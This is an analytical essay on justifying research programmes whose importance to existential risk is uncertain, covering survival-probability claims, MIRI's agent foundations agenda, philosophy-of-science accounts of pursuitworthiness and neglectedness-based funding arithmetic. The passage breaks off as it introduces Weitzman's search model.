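# Justifying research agendas when their importance to existential risk is uncertain

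## What kinds of claim are made for a research programme?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept. Extinction is the clearest case, but people could also survive and permanently lose nearly everything worth having. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds the case of a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and keeps some humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

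People who want to reduce existential risks tend to judge research by whether it affects survival, while other funders might judge it by whether it is interesting or useful. They reason that if the future could hold a vast number of good lives, losing it would be extremely bad. Even a tiny reduction in the probability of that loss could then, as Greaves notes, have very high expected value (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). Not everyone accepts that extinction would be so bad. It is unclear how bad it would be under ethical theories that count only benefits and harms to particular people. Some philosophers consider relieving suffering far more important than adding happiness, and a few think early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species. Greaves expects even these sceptics to count some other existential outcomes, such as permanent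 tyranny, as catastrophes on the same scale.

A person could also try to change things about the far future other than whether humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a future without that government is worth 1 when humanity survives, establishing it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, so it is the worse option even though it makes survival more likely. The claims that follow concern only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. An advocate who thinks a programme would improve the future in some other way needs a separate argument.

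### Good research and important research

A research programme is a connected body of questions and methods that people pursue over years, and a research agenda is its written plan. Funders had to distinguish a programme's quality from its importance long before anyone spoke of existential risk. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Weinberg (1964) argued that science would outgrow the money society could spend on it, forcing a choice between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so he had a professional interest in how that choice was made. According to Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, Weinberg separated internal criteria, which come from within a field (whether it is ripe for progress and whether its scientists are competent), from external criteria, which concern its worth to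 technology, science and society.

The merit claim is that a programme is good research by the standards of its field. It rests only on internal criteria, so specialists can settle it by reading the papers. The worthwhile, priority and essential claims all rest on one external criterion, survival, and specialists may have no particular insight into it.

Probabilities make the differences exact. Let S mean that humanity gets through some stated period, such as this century, without an existential catastrophe. Let R mean that the programme succeeds, with success defined by its advocates. P(S|R) is then the probability of survival if the programme succeeds, and P(S|not R) is the probability if it fails. Suppose, for example, that a group of plant breeders is trying to produce a staple crop that will grow in the cold and dim light after a nuclear war.

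### The worthwhile claim

To call the breeders' work worthwhile is to claim that more of it would reduce existential risk somewhat, without comparing it to any other research. At the core of the claim is an inequality:

P(S|R) > P(S|not R)

The worthwhile claim can be true even if success would improve the chance of survival only very slightly and indirectly. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) want researchers to analyse how their work bears on existential risk, but reject any rule that all work must show a direct reduction. They argue that failures in complex systems seldom have a single root cause, and that demanding a direct link excludes work on the conditions in which failures happen, such as a laboratory's safety culture or the cost of adding a safety feature. Someone who does such indirect work can still make the worthwhile claim, but must believe that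 the effect exists.

A weaker claim is that research *could* help. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) explained how each of twenty-nine directions in AI research might serve human survival. They did not rank the directions or guarantee that any would help, and they discussed the possible harmful side effects of every one. They remark that the document would have been very empty if they had included only directions without such effects. Research could help if its success raises the chance of survival in some circumstances. The worthwhile claim is that success raises that chance on balance, after counting the circumstances in which it does harm.

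An advocate also has to show that bringing about R would raise the chance of S, not just that the two tend to occur together. Breeding a new staple crop takes decades, so breeders will mostly succeed in worlds where peace has lasted for decades, and survival would be more common in those worlds even if nobody planted the new crop.

And even if success would help, more work might not, because extra money and people may do little for the chance of success. Suppose that effort affects survival only by way of success. Then the two parts multiply:

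gain in P(S) = (rise in P(R) from the extra effort) × (P(S|R) − P(S|not R))

A programme scores zero on this measure if it has already succeeded or cannot succeed, however much success matters. The measure needs further terms to account for work that leaves useful partial results or does damage along the way.

### The priority and essential claims

The priority claim is that the next researcher or dollar does more good in this programme than in its rivals. Its advocate has to estimate the gain described above from one more unit of effort, both for this programme and for each serious alternative, and show that this programme's gain is the largest. The claim therefore depends on facts about other people's research, and it can become false even if nothing in the programme changes.

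Someone who calls a research programme essential claims that catastrophe is very likely unless the programme succeeds. If S is avoiding catastrophe and R is the programme succeeding, the claim is that P(S|not R) is very low. There is no agreed threshold for "very low", though 5 per cent would surely qualify.

This condition is easy to meet on its own. If humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, then P(S|not R) is very low for every programme, including research on medieval coinage. An advocate who offers the essential claim as a reason to do the work therefore needs the worthwhile claim as well. The essential claim is also pessimistic. If P(S|not R) is 5 per cent and the programme has a one-in-ten chance of success, humanity's overall chance of survival cannot exceed 14.5 per cent, even if success would make survival certain.

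Two programmes can both be essential, as a parachute's canopy and cords are, but only one can be the best use of the next dollar unless they tie.

### One programme in four situations

Invented figures for the crop programme show that one claim can be true when another is false. The breeders are excellent plant scientists in every case, so the merit claim always holds.

Suppose first that the crop needs a fertiliser that no factory could make after a nuclear war. Developing the crop would then not change humanity's chance of survival, and since humanity will probably survive anyway, the claims that the research is worthwhile, a priority or essential all fail. Success could even lower the chance of survival if having a famine-proof crop in store made governments more willing to fight, though the plant science would be just as good.

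If the crop can grow without the fertiliser, the crop programme's success helps a little. The work is still worthwhile, but a team of engineers who make accidental missile launches less likely would do four times as much with the same money. Once those engineers have finished the cheap repairs, further money achieves less there. The crop programme then becomes the priority, though humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving without it.

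In the last situation, a war is close and no other food would sustain civilisation through it, so the crop is essential. But the breeders have run out of time, and more money would barely speed them up. Diplomats who could delay the war by twenty years would improve the breeders' chances far more than the breeders themselves could. The table counts only that effect of the diplomats' work.

| Situation | Survival if the programme fails | Survival if it succeeds | Rise in chance of success from $10 million | Gain in survival, chances in 10,000 | Gain from the same money in the best rival | Claims that hold |
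|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could grow the crop | 90% | 90% | 5 points | 0 | 4 | Merit |
| The crop helps a little | 90% | 90.2% | 5 points | 1 | 4 | Merit, worthwhile |
| The rival has done its cheap work | 90% | 90.2% | 5 points | 1 | 0.5 | Merit, worthwhile, priority |
| War is close and no other food exists | 5% | 50% | 0.01 points | 0.45 | 45 | Merit, worthwhile, essential |

The claims are usually ordered from merit up to essential, by how much an advocate seems to be asserting. But a higher claim does not always include the lower ones, as the last row shows. Survival can depend on a programme that is a poor place to spend the next ten million dollars.

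### MIRI and agent foundations

In AI safety, much of the argument over such claims has concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, under another name, to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky soon realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, theoretical work on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should think and decide. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out four topics under the heading "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), the label that later critics and defenders used. Research on realistic world models concerns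 how an agent can learn about an environment that contains it, whereas the standard theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. Research on decision theory concerns how an agent can work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do. This is hard when, for instance, a program plays against an exact copy of itself, because the two are bound to make the same move. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from the facts one has, as when someone has the full blueprint of a complicated machine but can't work out which chute a ball will drop from. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent could reason reliably about a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot compute in advance.

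That agenda contains claims of different strengths. Soares and Fallenstein write that the research will make it easier to develop aligned systems, which is a claim that the work is worthwhile. They say they chose problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specifically relevant to alignment, and unsafe to leave to future AI systems. Those reasons support a claim that the work is a priority, since they concern what an extra researcher would add that others would not. They also argue that in safety-critical applications "it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first", which leans towards claiming that the work is essential but doesn't quite say so.

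Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found the same ambiguity across the wider debate. One of the arguments they collected is only that the work has some value for AI safety. They judge it easier to defend than the rest but less interesting, because it doesn't help decide how to divide resources between agendas. In the other arguments, as they read them, agent foundations is both the most important kind of safety research and necessary for aligning smarter-than-human AI. Those arguments combine the priority and essential claims, and the crop example shows why an advocate should argue for them separately.

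MIRI's later decisions show that these claims can be judged separately. MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and in a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that the agent foundations team was leaving to work independently. It praised the team for "some stellar work over the years" but explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. In the terms used here, they still thought the programme had merit but had lost faith in P(R).

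MIRI still thinks somebody must solve the alignment problem. It holds that human extinction is the default outcome and that AI development should stop until there is a solution. Yet according to MIRI's *Research*, alignment work is now "a fairly small part" of what the institute does, and its main aim is to halt the development of increasingly general AI. This is close to the crop programme's last situation, with policy staff in place of the diplomats. A reader of the June newsletter asked why MIRI doesn't pay for research on the problems that need solving, if the point of a pause is to use the extra time. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, but added, "I consider its existence net-positive".

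## Can research be worth pursuing before anyone knows whether it matters?

Anyone who claims that a research programme matters for human survival has to estimate what its success would achieve, and nobody can do that well early on. Philosophers of science have studied the more general puzzle of why reasonable people ever work on new ideas, which start with little evidence behind them.

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who distrusted every fixed rule of scientific method, stressed a problem that new theories face. An established theory has had years to build up successes, while a new rival usually explains less and conflicts with some known facts. If scientists may work only on the theory that the evidence favours, they will always choose the established one, and nobody will do the work that might produce evidence for its rival. Laudan and Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the disunity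 of method*, called this the problem of innovation.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Larry Laudan had already offered a solution in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by separating two attitudes to a theory. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) gives the example of scientists relying on a theory to decide whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer. To pursue a theory is to work on it by stating it more precisely, deriving its consequences, testing them and trying it on new cases. A theory is pursuit-worthy if it deserves that further work, which is different from deserving belief.

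Scientists often pursue theories they do not accept. Barseghyan and Shaw (2017), in *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates*, point out that physicists do not accept any string theory as the best description of nature, yet many of them think such theories promising enough to develop. For most of the seventeenth century, a few astronomers worked on the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun before their profession accepted it. James Clerk Maxwell developed the kinetic theory of gases without accepting it. Physicists even study models they know to be false. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of the Ising model of magnetism, which grossly and deliberately distorts real magnets.

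A reason to pursue a theory need not be evidence that the theory is true. Fleisher (2022) lists several such reasons in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*: a theory may be easy to test, come with a useful analogy, or suggest new experiments. A doctor reasons the same way when she orders a cheap, decisive blood test for an unlikely disease before an expensive scan for one she still considers more likely.

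### Judging a programme by its record

Laudan gave separate rules for accepting a research tradition (roughly, a research programme) and for pursuing one. He held that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, with important problems counting for more, but that it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals.

Suppose an old research tradition has solved 100 problems and solves 2 more a year, while a rival that began three years ago has solved 15, or 5 a year. Under Laudan's rules, scientists should accept the old tradition but may work on the new one. If both keep up their pace, the new one will catch up in about 28 years.

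Now suppose that someone thought of a third tradition last week. It has solved nothing, so it has no rate of progress to compare. Under Laudan's rule, faster progress is enough to make pursuit rational but isn't required, so the rule allows work on the new tradition without giving any reason for it. The three-year-old rival was in the same position in its first week, and somebody had to start on it then. The rule explains why more scientists might join a young programme, but not why the first ones started it. This mattered in practice for young fields. When von Eckardt (1990) criticised the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, the main test case was cognitive science, and people were still arguing about whether that field was worth pursuing.

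Virmajoki (2023) observes in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* that a mature programme's past success does not guarantee that it will solve the next problem, or that it will do better than other uses of the same money. Discoveries may also become more expensive as a programme ages.

A field's rate of progress also depends on how many people work in it. If 100 physicists in a fashionable field solve 20 problems a year and 3 physicists in a neglected field solve 3, the fashionable field is progressing faster, though each person in the neglected one solves five times as many. Duerr and Fischer apply this point to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. After a productive first decade, it stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and dropped out of mainstream physics, then had a major revival. If a programme had to progress faster than its rivals to be worth pursuing, general relativity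 would not have been worth pursuing for thirty years. Duerr and Fischer see this as a reason not to make the rate of progress a requirement, since a low rate may mean only that most scientists are working on something more fashionable. Their case is persuasive partly because we know that general relativity revived, which a physicist in 1940 did not know.

### Lulls and decline

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should judge a research programme by how it changes when facts conflict with it. In his account, the theories in a programme share a "hard core" that its members refuse to give up, so they respond to conflicting facts by changing other assumptions. Such a change is progressive if it predicts something new, observation confirms at least part of the prediction, and the change follows the programme's own plan for developing its ideas. A programme whose changes fail any of these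 conditions is degenerating.

Newtonian astronomy shows how the test works. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Some astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This was progressive, because in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the calculations for Neptune, again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

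Lakatos thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, because it might recover. Feyerabend replied that without a time limit, nobody could ever criticise a scientist for carrying on, and Lakatos's standards were only "a verbal ornament". But he argued that Lakatos's own reasoning also counted against setting a limit. If it is unwise to throw out a faulty theory at birth because it might improve, as Lakatos had said, it is just as unwise to throw out a declining programme that might recover. A ten-year limit starting in 1925, for example, would have ended work on general relativity two decades before its revival.

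Barseghyan and Shaw think Lakatos and Feyerabend were answering different questions. Lakatos was mainly explaining how to judge how well research programmes are doing, so that scientists know which one to accept at the moment. Feyerabend wanted to know when scientists should stop pursuing a programme. On this reading, Lakatos could reasonably reply that people may work on whatever they like, but everyone should be honest about how well each programme is doing.

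That reply fails as soon as the work costs money, as Lakatos knew. He also wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from scientists who stick with a degenerating programme, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. Barseghyan and Shaw acknowledge that cutting off support makes pursuit almost impossible in practice. So Lakatos was giving advice about pursuit, and the foundations would have needed a way to tell a lull from a decline while it is happening, which Feyerabend said Lakatos could not supply.

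### Promise without a record

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) came closer to describing the first wave of scientists. Kuhn argued that a mature science normally works within a single paradigm, a set of exemplary achievements that guides which problems researchers tackle and how. When a paradigm runs into crisis, some scientists move to a new one. Kuhn said they must make this decision on faith, based "less on past achievement than on future promise".

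In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer find two stages in Kuhn's account. The first supporters of a paradigm may have little more than a feeling that it is on the right track, sometimes for aesthetic reasons they cannot put into words. Kuhn admitted that such feelings often mislead. But these supporters may develop the paradigm far enough to produce arguments that can persuade others, and scientists can then debate its promise rationally.

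Šešelja and Straßer also distinguish two questions a scientist may ask about a theory. The first is whether she should pursue it herself. She can usually say yes to only one theory, since a person can work on only one or two things at a time. The second is whether it would be good for science if somebody pursued it, and she can say yes to that about several rival theories without leaving her own. Kuhn mostly wrote as if there were only the first question. The priority claim and the worthwhile claim differ in a similar way, since a referee can call a colleague's programme worth someone's time without saying that the next researcher should join it.

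Scientists who judge promise by different standards can help each other. Suppose one geologist favors theories that explain many different facts, and another insists on surprising predictions that come true. The first may start work on a new theory years before the second would. If her work eventually produces successful predictions of that kind, the theory meets both standards and the two agree. This is roughly how Laudan and Laudan explain innovation, which they argue would be inexplicable if all scientists in a field judged theories by identical standards.

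Feyerabend saw a further benefit in rival theories. Scientists tend to set aside facts that don't fit the accepted theory until someone proposes an alternative that might explain them, so developing the alternative helps test the accepted theory even if the alternative turns out to be wrong. Kuhn, however, thought that pursuing more than one paradigm in normal times wasted time and talent.

### Weighing virtues against costs

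Duerr and Fischer try to replace Kuhn's faith with reasoned judgement. They start from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who noticed that scientists can think of far more hypotheses than they can test. Peirce concluded that choosing among them was an economic problem. A researcher should consider how much knowledge a project might produce, how likely it is to do so, and how much effort it will take.

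Sometimes it is easy to judge that research is worth pursuing. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists argued that the experiment would be valuable whatever the result, because finding the particle would be a major discovery and ruling it out would be just as informative. Most projects offer no such guarantee. Fischer concedes that there are few general guidelines for comparing one gain in knowledge with another, and that this is partly why the decisions are hard.

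In their virtue-economic account, Duerr and Fischer measure the possible benefits of an idea by its theoretical virtues, the qualities that scientists generally want in a theory. These include fitting the evidence, explaining a lot, connecting things that had seemed unrelated, being consistent, and leading to further ideas. Philosophers disagree about whether some virtues, such as simplicity, are any reason to believe a theory, but these virtues are much less controversial as reasons to work on one. An idea does not need to have the virtues yet, as long as there is a reasonable prospect that more work would bring them out.

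An idea's virtues also indicate how much work it will take to pursue. A mathematically simple idea is easier to work with. One that fits well with established science lets researchers use results they would otherwise have to produce themselves, and an analogy with a familiar field may let them use its methods. An idea with none of these advantages may still be worth pursuing, but its potential benefit must be larger.

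No formula turns these considerations into an answer, so each judge has to decide how much weight to give each virtue. Duerr and Fischer ask judges to check their weights against theories they already regard as great achievements and against their general views about science. Someone who values simplicity above everything else but admires a successful, complicated theory has to revise one of those opinions. The account allows for careful judges to disagree even after these checks.

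It also requires judges who know the science well and have no personal stake in the result. Duerr and Fischer think that funding agencies and hiring committees manage to find such people when things go well. That is plausible in a large field. But in a small new one, the people who understand the work best usually have careers that depend on it, and outsiders may not understand it well enough to see its promise.

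Duerr and Fischer also weigh only benefits to knowledge against mental effort, leaving money and practical usefulness to later work. Someone who followed their account perfectly could therefore conclude that a programme is worth pursuing as science without having considered whether the world needs it.

### Competent research that may not matter

In 1963, Alvin Weinberg first published criteria meant for the decision that this leaves open. His internal criteria are close to what Duerr and Fischer's judges would assess. One of his external criteria was a field's value to science, meaning how much it illuminates neighboring fields, so scientists' high opinion of work in their own field could not establish even this. He thought high-energy physics had excellent people and deep problems but did poorly on the external criteria because its results had little bearing on other sciences or on human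 welfare.

Many scientists dislike this way of thinking, especially where technology is concerned. In *What is the Value of Science?*, Moulines considers it a serious mistake to value research for the technology it leads to, and thinks this mistake has been impoverishing science for decades. But someone who rejects technology as the measure still needs a way to decide which questions are worth answering. A careful team could count the grains of sand on a particular beach, for example, but hardly anyone would fund the work.

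In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science aims at significant truths, and that significance depends on human interests, including plain curiosity. In his ideal, which he called well-ordered science, research priorities match what citizens would choose, within moral limits, after learning about the options and each other's needs. He did not expect scientists and policymakers to manage this unaided. Even when they try to think broadly about the common good, he wrote in a passage that Virmajoki quotes, their visions are "still partial and limited".

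The significance of a problem also affects how much solving it counts as progress. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, points out that a programme that promises to solve many new but uninteresting problems is less worth pursuing than it would be if its focus were more important. A good question makes a programme more worth pursuing even before anyone has made progress on the answer. Lichtenstein argues that when scientists seem to disagree about which theory is best, they are often disagreeing about which questions matter most, or about which theory will do best in future.

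Molinari (2026), in a conference talk, went further and argued that some science is worthless. Molinari distinguishes the aims that define a programme from external aims, which are aims in other fields that the work might serve as a by-product. On this view, a pursuit is worthless if its research community is small, its goals hardly overlap with those of other scientific communities, and it has few achievable external aims. Molinari's two main examples are classification schemes that refer mostly to themselves and speculative modelling that explores possibilities for their own sake. Molinari insists that calling such work worthless is different from saying that it isn't worth pursuing in the usual sense, since it may be competent and do well by its own aims.

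The category seems real, but it is hard to apply to an ongoing programme. In 1940, general relativity had a small community, had drifted away from the rest of physics, and had few obvious uses. It escapes Molinari's third condition only if one counts uses that nobody had yet foreseen, such as the corrections that satellite navigation now depends on. A funder who must count unforeseen uses can't tell in advance which programmes are worthless, but one who may ignore them would have had grounds to dismiss general relativity.

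Molinari's argument shows that calling research "worth pursuing" is incomplete without saying what goal it serves. Šešelja and two colleagues made the same point in a definition that Virmajoki adopts, on which pursuing something is rational for a person or group if it promotes a particular set of goals. Those goals may be ethical or social as well as scientific. The programme to breed the nuclear-winter crop could be excellent for understanding how plants cope with cold but useless for keeping people alive, so evidence of its promise for the first goal is not necessarily evidence of its promise for the second.

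### Can anyone recognise promise in advance?

Jamie Shaw doubts that there can be general criteria for which ideas are worth pursuing, though philosophers have proposed many. *What Should We Do in Science?* reproduces seven that Shaw had collected. Some favor ideas that could handle a field's outstanding problems, while others favor ideas with potential explanatory power or those most likely to be true for the least effort. Shaw objects that applying any of them depends on scientists' current beliefs, which research can change.

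Feyerabend's favourite example was Galileo. Critics argued that if the Earth moved, a tower would travel on while a stone dropped from it was falling, yet the stone lands at the tower's foot. This was a strong objection by the physics of the time. Galileo answered it with a new account of motion, in which the stone shares the tower's movement. A committee that judged his programme by the old physics would have been using a standard that the programme was about to replace. Shaw concludes, following Feyerabend, that the right standard may be available only after the research is finished, so that "we can only determine that research is pursuitworthy in retrospect".

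This doubt is about criteria that are supposed to work everywhere, so it is less extreme than the slogan "anything goes", which people often attribute to Feyerabend. In *Against Method*, he denied that the slogan was his principle and called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". Shaw accepts that scientists can sometimes predict aspects of future research with reasonable success.

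Virmajoki has two replies. The first is that Shaw's argument assumes science will change radically, which may happen but is only one of the futures worth preparing for. The second is that people can know useful things about research without predicting its results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but engineers can judge whether an expensive experiment is good enough to help find out. Virmajoki therefore suggests mapping several possible futures for science and asking which of them a given criterion would prepare science for. For instance, a rule that favours backup theories is valuable if accepted theories may fall into crisis, but wasteful if they never do. This is a sensible way to compare criteria, but it gives a funder less help in choosing between two programmes, and Virmajoki does not claim to offer a criterion for that.

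Another reply is that Shaw sets too high a standard for calling research "pursuit-worthy". Duerr and Fischer treat whether a pursuit is reasonable as separate from whether it will lead to progress or a dead end. They mention an argument by the philosopher Brian Pitts that, until the late 1910s, a rival to general relativity was the better theory to work on, given a moderate preference for simple ideas that fit with existing physics. If Pitts is right, a physicist who chose the rival in 1916 made a reasonable choice, and could have known so at the time, even though the theory later failed.

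I find this reply convincing for ordinary research, where the work is unlikely to overturn the standards that judges apply to it.

It helps less with a programme like Galileo's, because the judges would have estimated the odds using the physics he was about to overturn.

DiMarco and Khalifa, in *Sins of inquiry* (2022), look for faults in research rather than listing promising features. They treat research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and hold that critics may object when researchers breach those norms. A reviewer can identify a breach without forecasting anything. But Duerr and Fischer object that most projects have some faults. A funder with a limited budget still has to decide which projects' faults matter least.

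Molinari replies to Shaw that if nobody can tell promising pursuits from unpromising ones in advance, every pursuit has an equal claim to support, which Molinari considers absurd as advice. It would be odd to fund people who count grains of sand as generously as a cancer laboratory. But such an extreme case doesn't show that anyone can rank the many respectable programmes in between.

Shaw (2018) has proposed that funders choose some research by lottery. This spares them from pretending to foresee what the research will find, and it gives unfashionable ideas a chance that a committee might refuse them. But someone must still decide which proposals can enter. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wants science to support many rival approaches, leaves a similar gap, since he has said that his pluralism concerns how many approaches to support, not which ones. If funders admitted every competent proposal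 to the lottery, an advocate would need to establish only the merit claim to enter, and the question of importance would not come up until someone asked how much money the lottery should distribute.

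## How small a chance of mattering can justify the work?

A funder with money for one more researcher may have to choose between a large programme that will probably matter for survival and a small one that probably won't. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, often compare such options by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created this framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a numerical version for people choosing a career.

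Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase the effort. Multiplying them gives the good that one more person would do, because everything else cancels:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

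Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, that 100 people work on it, and that a 1% increase in effort would solve 0.1% of it. One more person is a 1% increase, so that person would save about 1,000 lives.

The expected value of the work falls in proportion to its chance of success. For example, 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

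### Long odds and few researchers

Neglected problems rank higher in this framework because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities. The most common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why a research field might behave like this. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take a year to solve, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred. If people start with the easy ones, the first ten solutions take 10 years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. As long as the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, every tenfold increase in effort yields roughly the same benefit.

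Cotton-Barratt gives drug research in the United States as an example of this pattern. Spending grew exponentially while the number of approved drugs rose roughly linearly, though he says other causes may have contributed.

Now let p be the chance that a programme matters, in the sense that progress in it would improve humanity's chance of survival. Let n be the number of researchers already in it, and let k stand for the stakes and the tractability together. Under logarithmic returns:

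expected value of the programme = p × k × log n

value of the next researcher ≈ p × k ÷ n

The second line is the derivative of the first. If two programmes have the same k, a funder can compare them by dividing each one's p by its n.

Suppose programme A has 10 researchers and a 10% chance of mattering, about the chance Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy gave MIRI's theoretical work of being helpful. Programme B has 200 researchers and a 50% chance. Dividing p by n gives 0.01 for A and 0.0025 for B, so A's next researcher is worth four times as much as B's, even though B is five times as likely to matter. (Without the approximation the ratio is 3.8, because one person is a large addition to a team of ten.) The two programmes tie if A's chance falls to 2.5%, or if A keeps its 10% chance and grows to 40 researchers.

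This is a claim that A should take priority, and it depends on k being the same for both programmes. In an established field, people can estimate k from its track record. Cotton-Barratt supposes that spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and that healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. A programme that began last year has no such record, so its advocates have to guess how quickly effort will turn into progress.

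They also have to consider replaceability, or how much of the same work others would do anyway. If somebody else would make the same advance ten years later, the extra researcher has only brought it forward by ten years. That helps humanity survive only if the advance would otherwise have come too late.

### When a programme is too small

The value of the next researcher in the formula grows without limit as n approaches zero, so a question that nobody has studied appears to be the best one to work on. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the framework fails at zero, because zero effort can't be increased by a percentage.

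In practice, the first people in a field may achieve very little. *A cause can be too neglected*, another essay on the forum, describes the difficulties of starting work on the welfare of baitfish, which almost nobody had considered. The first staff have no earlier work to build on and no experienced colleagues to learn from, and they must persuade donors to care about a problem new to them. One more person may do little good at that stage, but a donor who can pay for twenty may get the field past these difficulties. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* treats logarithmic returns as the most plausible general rule but accepts that returns may increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. Programme A, with ten researchers, is well below that threshold.

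Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled how research quality depends on group size. They concluded that interactions between members matter more than the members' average ability. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) uses ratings of British research groups to distinguish two critical masses. Groups below the lower one are vulnerable in the long term, while adding people to groups above the upper one still improves quality, but more slowly.

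*Academic research groups* (2015) reports that several citation analyses found no evidence for the older idea that research is poor below some threshold of group size and acceptable above it. In the newer model, quality per head instead rises steadily with size, so the total strength of a small group rises faster than its headcount. For instance, if quality per head is 1 plus a tenth of the group's size, the first member adds 1.1 to the group's strength and the eleventh adds 3.1. Under logarithmic returns, the eleventh would add much less than the second.

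These studies concern individual groups. A field may contain many groups, so returns could rise within each one while falling across the field. But a new programme often consists of a single group, so the distinction doesn't help it much.

Returns may also diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's comparison of the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. If progress grows with the square root of n, the value of the next researcher is proportional to p ÷ √n, which is about 0.032 for A and 0.035 for B. A's fourfold advantage becomes a small disadvantage, even though the estimated chance that each programme matters hasn't changed. Cotton-Barratt notes that counting first-rate contributors is an uncertain way to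 measure progress, but a funder comparing A with B has little better evidence about which curve to use.

A further difficulty is that some research, such as developing a vaccine, is worth almost nothing until it is complete. *Against neglectedness* calls problems of this kind "clustered value problems" and suggests that AI safety may be one, if any flaw in the final system would be disastrous. When a problem needs a fixed amount of work, the first hour contributes as much to the solution as the last, so there is no reason to expect diminishing returns.

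But researchers seldom know how much work a problem needs. If a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100 years of labour, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000, then going from 10 years to 100 gives a one-in-three chance of solving it, and gaining the next third takes another 900 years. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic again, as Cotton-Barratt found for single problems of unknown difficulty, even though the benefit will arrive all at once or never.

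In that case, n should count all the work done so far, since a one-off solution depends on the whole history of effort. If A's 10 researchers have worked for 20 years and B's 200 researchers started last year, each programme has used 200 researcher-years. B's next year of work is then worth five times as much as A's. An advocate who calls a small, old programme neglected because it has few researchers is overlooking the work already done.

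Neglect may also be a warning, because, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out, other funders may know something about a cause that you don't. Perhaps only ten people work on A because hundreds of others looked at it and decided that it had no chance. Neglect is more encouraging when something else explains it, such as academic fashion or a lack of concern for future generations. People who score research areas for neglect, as Andrew Critch did for AI, need to know why an area is neglected as well as how neglected it is.

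### Trying the long shot first

So far the funder has had to choose one programme. If there is time to try both in turn, a programme's low chance of success may even be a reason to try it first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

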